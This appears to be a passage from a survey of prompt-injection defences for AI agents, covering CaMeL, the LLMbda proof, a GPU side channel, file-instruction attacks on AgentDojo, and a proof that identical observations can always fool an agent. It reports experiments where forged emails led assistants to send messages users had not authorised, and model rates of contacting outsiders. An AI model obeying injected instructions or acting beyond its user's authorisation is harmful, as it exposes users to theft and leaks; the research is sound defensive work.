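*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests treating errors as ordinary results, so that success and failure follow the same steps, and making sensitive operations always take as long as their slowest case. Garby and colleagues go further with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and a computer-checked proof that secret data can't affect a program's public results, except through whether the program finishes. Explicit exceptions for untrusted data don't weaken this protection of secrets.

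Such a proof covers the program but not the hardware it runs on. *PolicySniff* (2026) describes an observer who shares a graphics processor with an agent and measures how the observer's own computations run. The observer can infer from these measurements which policy the agent is working under, without any visible tool call.

### When the user wants the document obeyed

A tenant might tell her assistant to do whatever her landlord's letter says. Under Qu and colleagues' definition, the letter's instructions are then authorised within the limits she has set, so a thief who alters the letter gains the same authority.

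Garby and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program contained an endorsement, an explicit step that marks untrusted data as trusted.

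Without endorsements, the agent resisted this attack too, but it completed fewer legitimate tasks. The completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5, although both differences are well within the margin of error. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks a limit of any defence based on where data comes from. To stop them without also blocking legitimate files, the agent would have to judge whether a file's contents are suspicious.

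A fixed plan may not help either. One AgentDojo request asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. In tests without its data policies, CaMeL wrote a program that had an option for every tool and used the file's text to choose among them. Two attacks that a fixed plan normally stops then succeeded without violating control-flow integrity (CFI), because every option was in the plan. This is an extreme case of branch steering. The program smbclient, which sends a user's commands to a file server, had the same weakness under ordinary CFI.

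### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that in some cases no policy can avoid mistakes. Suppose the tenant's assistant receives an email from her landlord's address that gives a new account number. The landlord may have changed banks, or a thief may have broken into the landlord's mailbox and written exactly the same email, and the assistant has no other evidence to tell it which happened.

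Let O(w) be everything the assistant can observe in situation w, including its memory, the results of its tools and any checks it has made. Call the honest situation w⁺ and the attack w⁻. The assistant's policy π gives the probability that it pays after a given observation. If

O(w⁺) = O(w⁻)

then π must give the same probability, p, in both situations:

| Situation | Right decision | Probability of a mistake |
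|---|---|---|
| The landlord has changed banks | Pay | 1 − p |
| A thief wrote the email | Don't pay | p |

The two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. An assistant that always makes the same decision on the same evidence will be wrong in one of the situations. A better model can't change this, because the proof doesn't depend on how the assistant reasons.

The proof has three premises. The action must be right in one situation and wrong in the other. The attacker must be able to create the second situation using only the inputs they control, without contradicting anything the assistant has verified. The assistant's observations must be identical in both situations. The proof also assumes a settled standard for which action is right.

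Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that the problem persists whatever checks an agent has, but they assume rather than prove that some such pair of situations always remains. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents act more independently, which is plausible but depends on what people let agents do. The proof also doesn't establish how often either mistake will happen. If nearly all emails about new accounts are honest, an assistant that always pays will rarely be wrong, but it will pay whenever the email is fraudulent.

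Their experiments show that current models also make mistakes they could avoid. In 150 scenarios, an attacking model repeatedly revised emails to persuade an assistant to send a message its user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of them, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Many of the successful emails quoted a forged message in which the user seemed to give permission. An assistant that could search the user's sent mail might have avoided this mistake by checking whether the message existed. The assistant had also been instructed to send messages, when appropriate, without asking the user first.

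*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a different kind of limit, on defences that rewrite prompts before they reach the model. If such a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it can't make every output safe. This result doesn't cover fixed blocklists or human review, so it has little bearing on gates that check tool calls.

### How to change the odds

Verification can make the two situations look different. If the tenant phones her landlord on the number in her lease and he confirms the new account, the proof no longer applies to that pair of situations. Another pair may still look the same, for instance if the thief has also taken over the landlord's phone. Each kind of check covers only some of the claims an attacker could make.

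Asking the tenant for approval helps only if she has, or can get, information that the assistant lacks. If the approval request shows her only the email, the honest and fraudulent cases look the same to her, and the same proof applies to her decision. Unlike approval fatigue, this problem would remain even if she read every request carefully.

Narrower permissions let the tenant choose which mistake to risk, though they don't remove the trade-off. An assistant that can pay only saved accounts has p = 0 for a new one, so it will never pay the thief, but it will also fail to pay a landlord who has changed banks until she saves the new number. That is usually the better mistake, because she can still pay late rent but may not recover stolen money. A limit of one payment a month, up to the amount of her rent, would also cap her loss if something else went wrong.

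Restricting the task in plain words can help too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked an assistant to do two things. The user had authorised the first, such as updating a record, but not the second, writing to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that all outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A gate that checks every recipient's address could enforce this rule without relying on the model.
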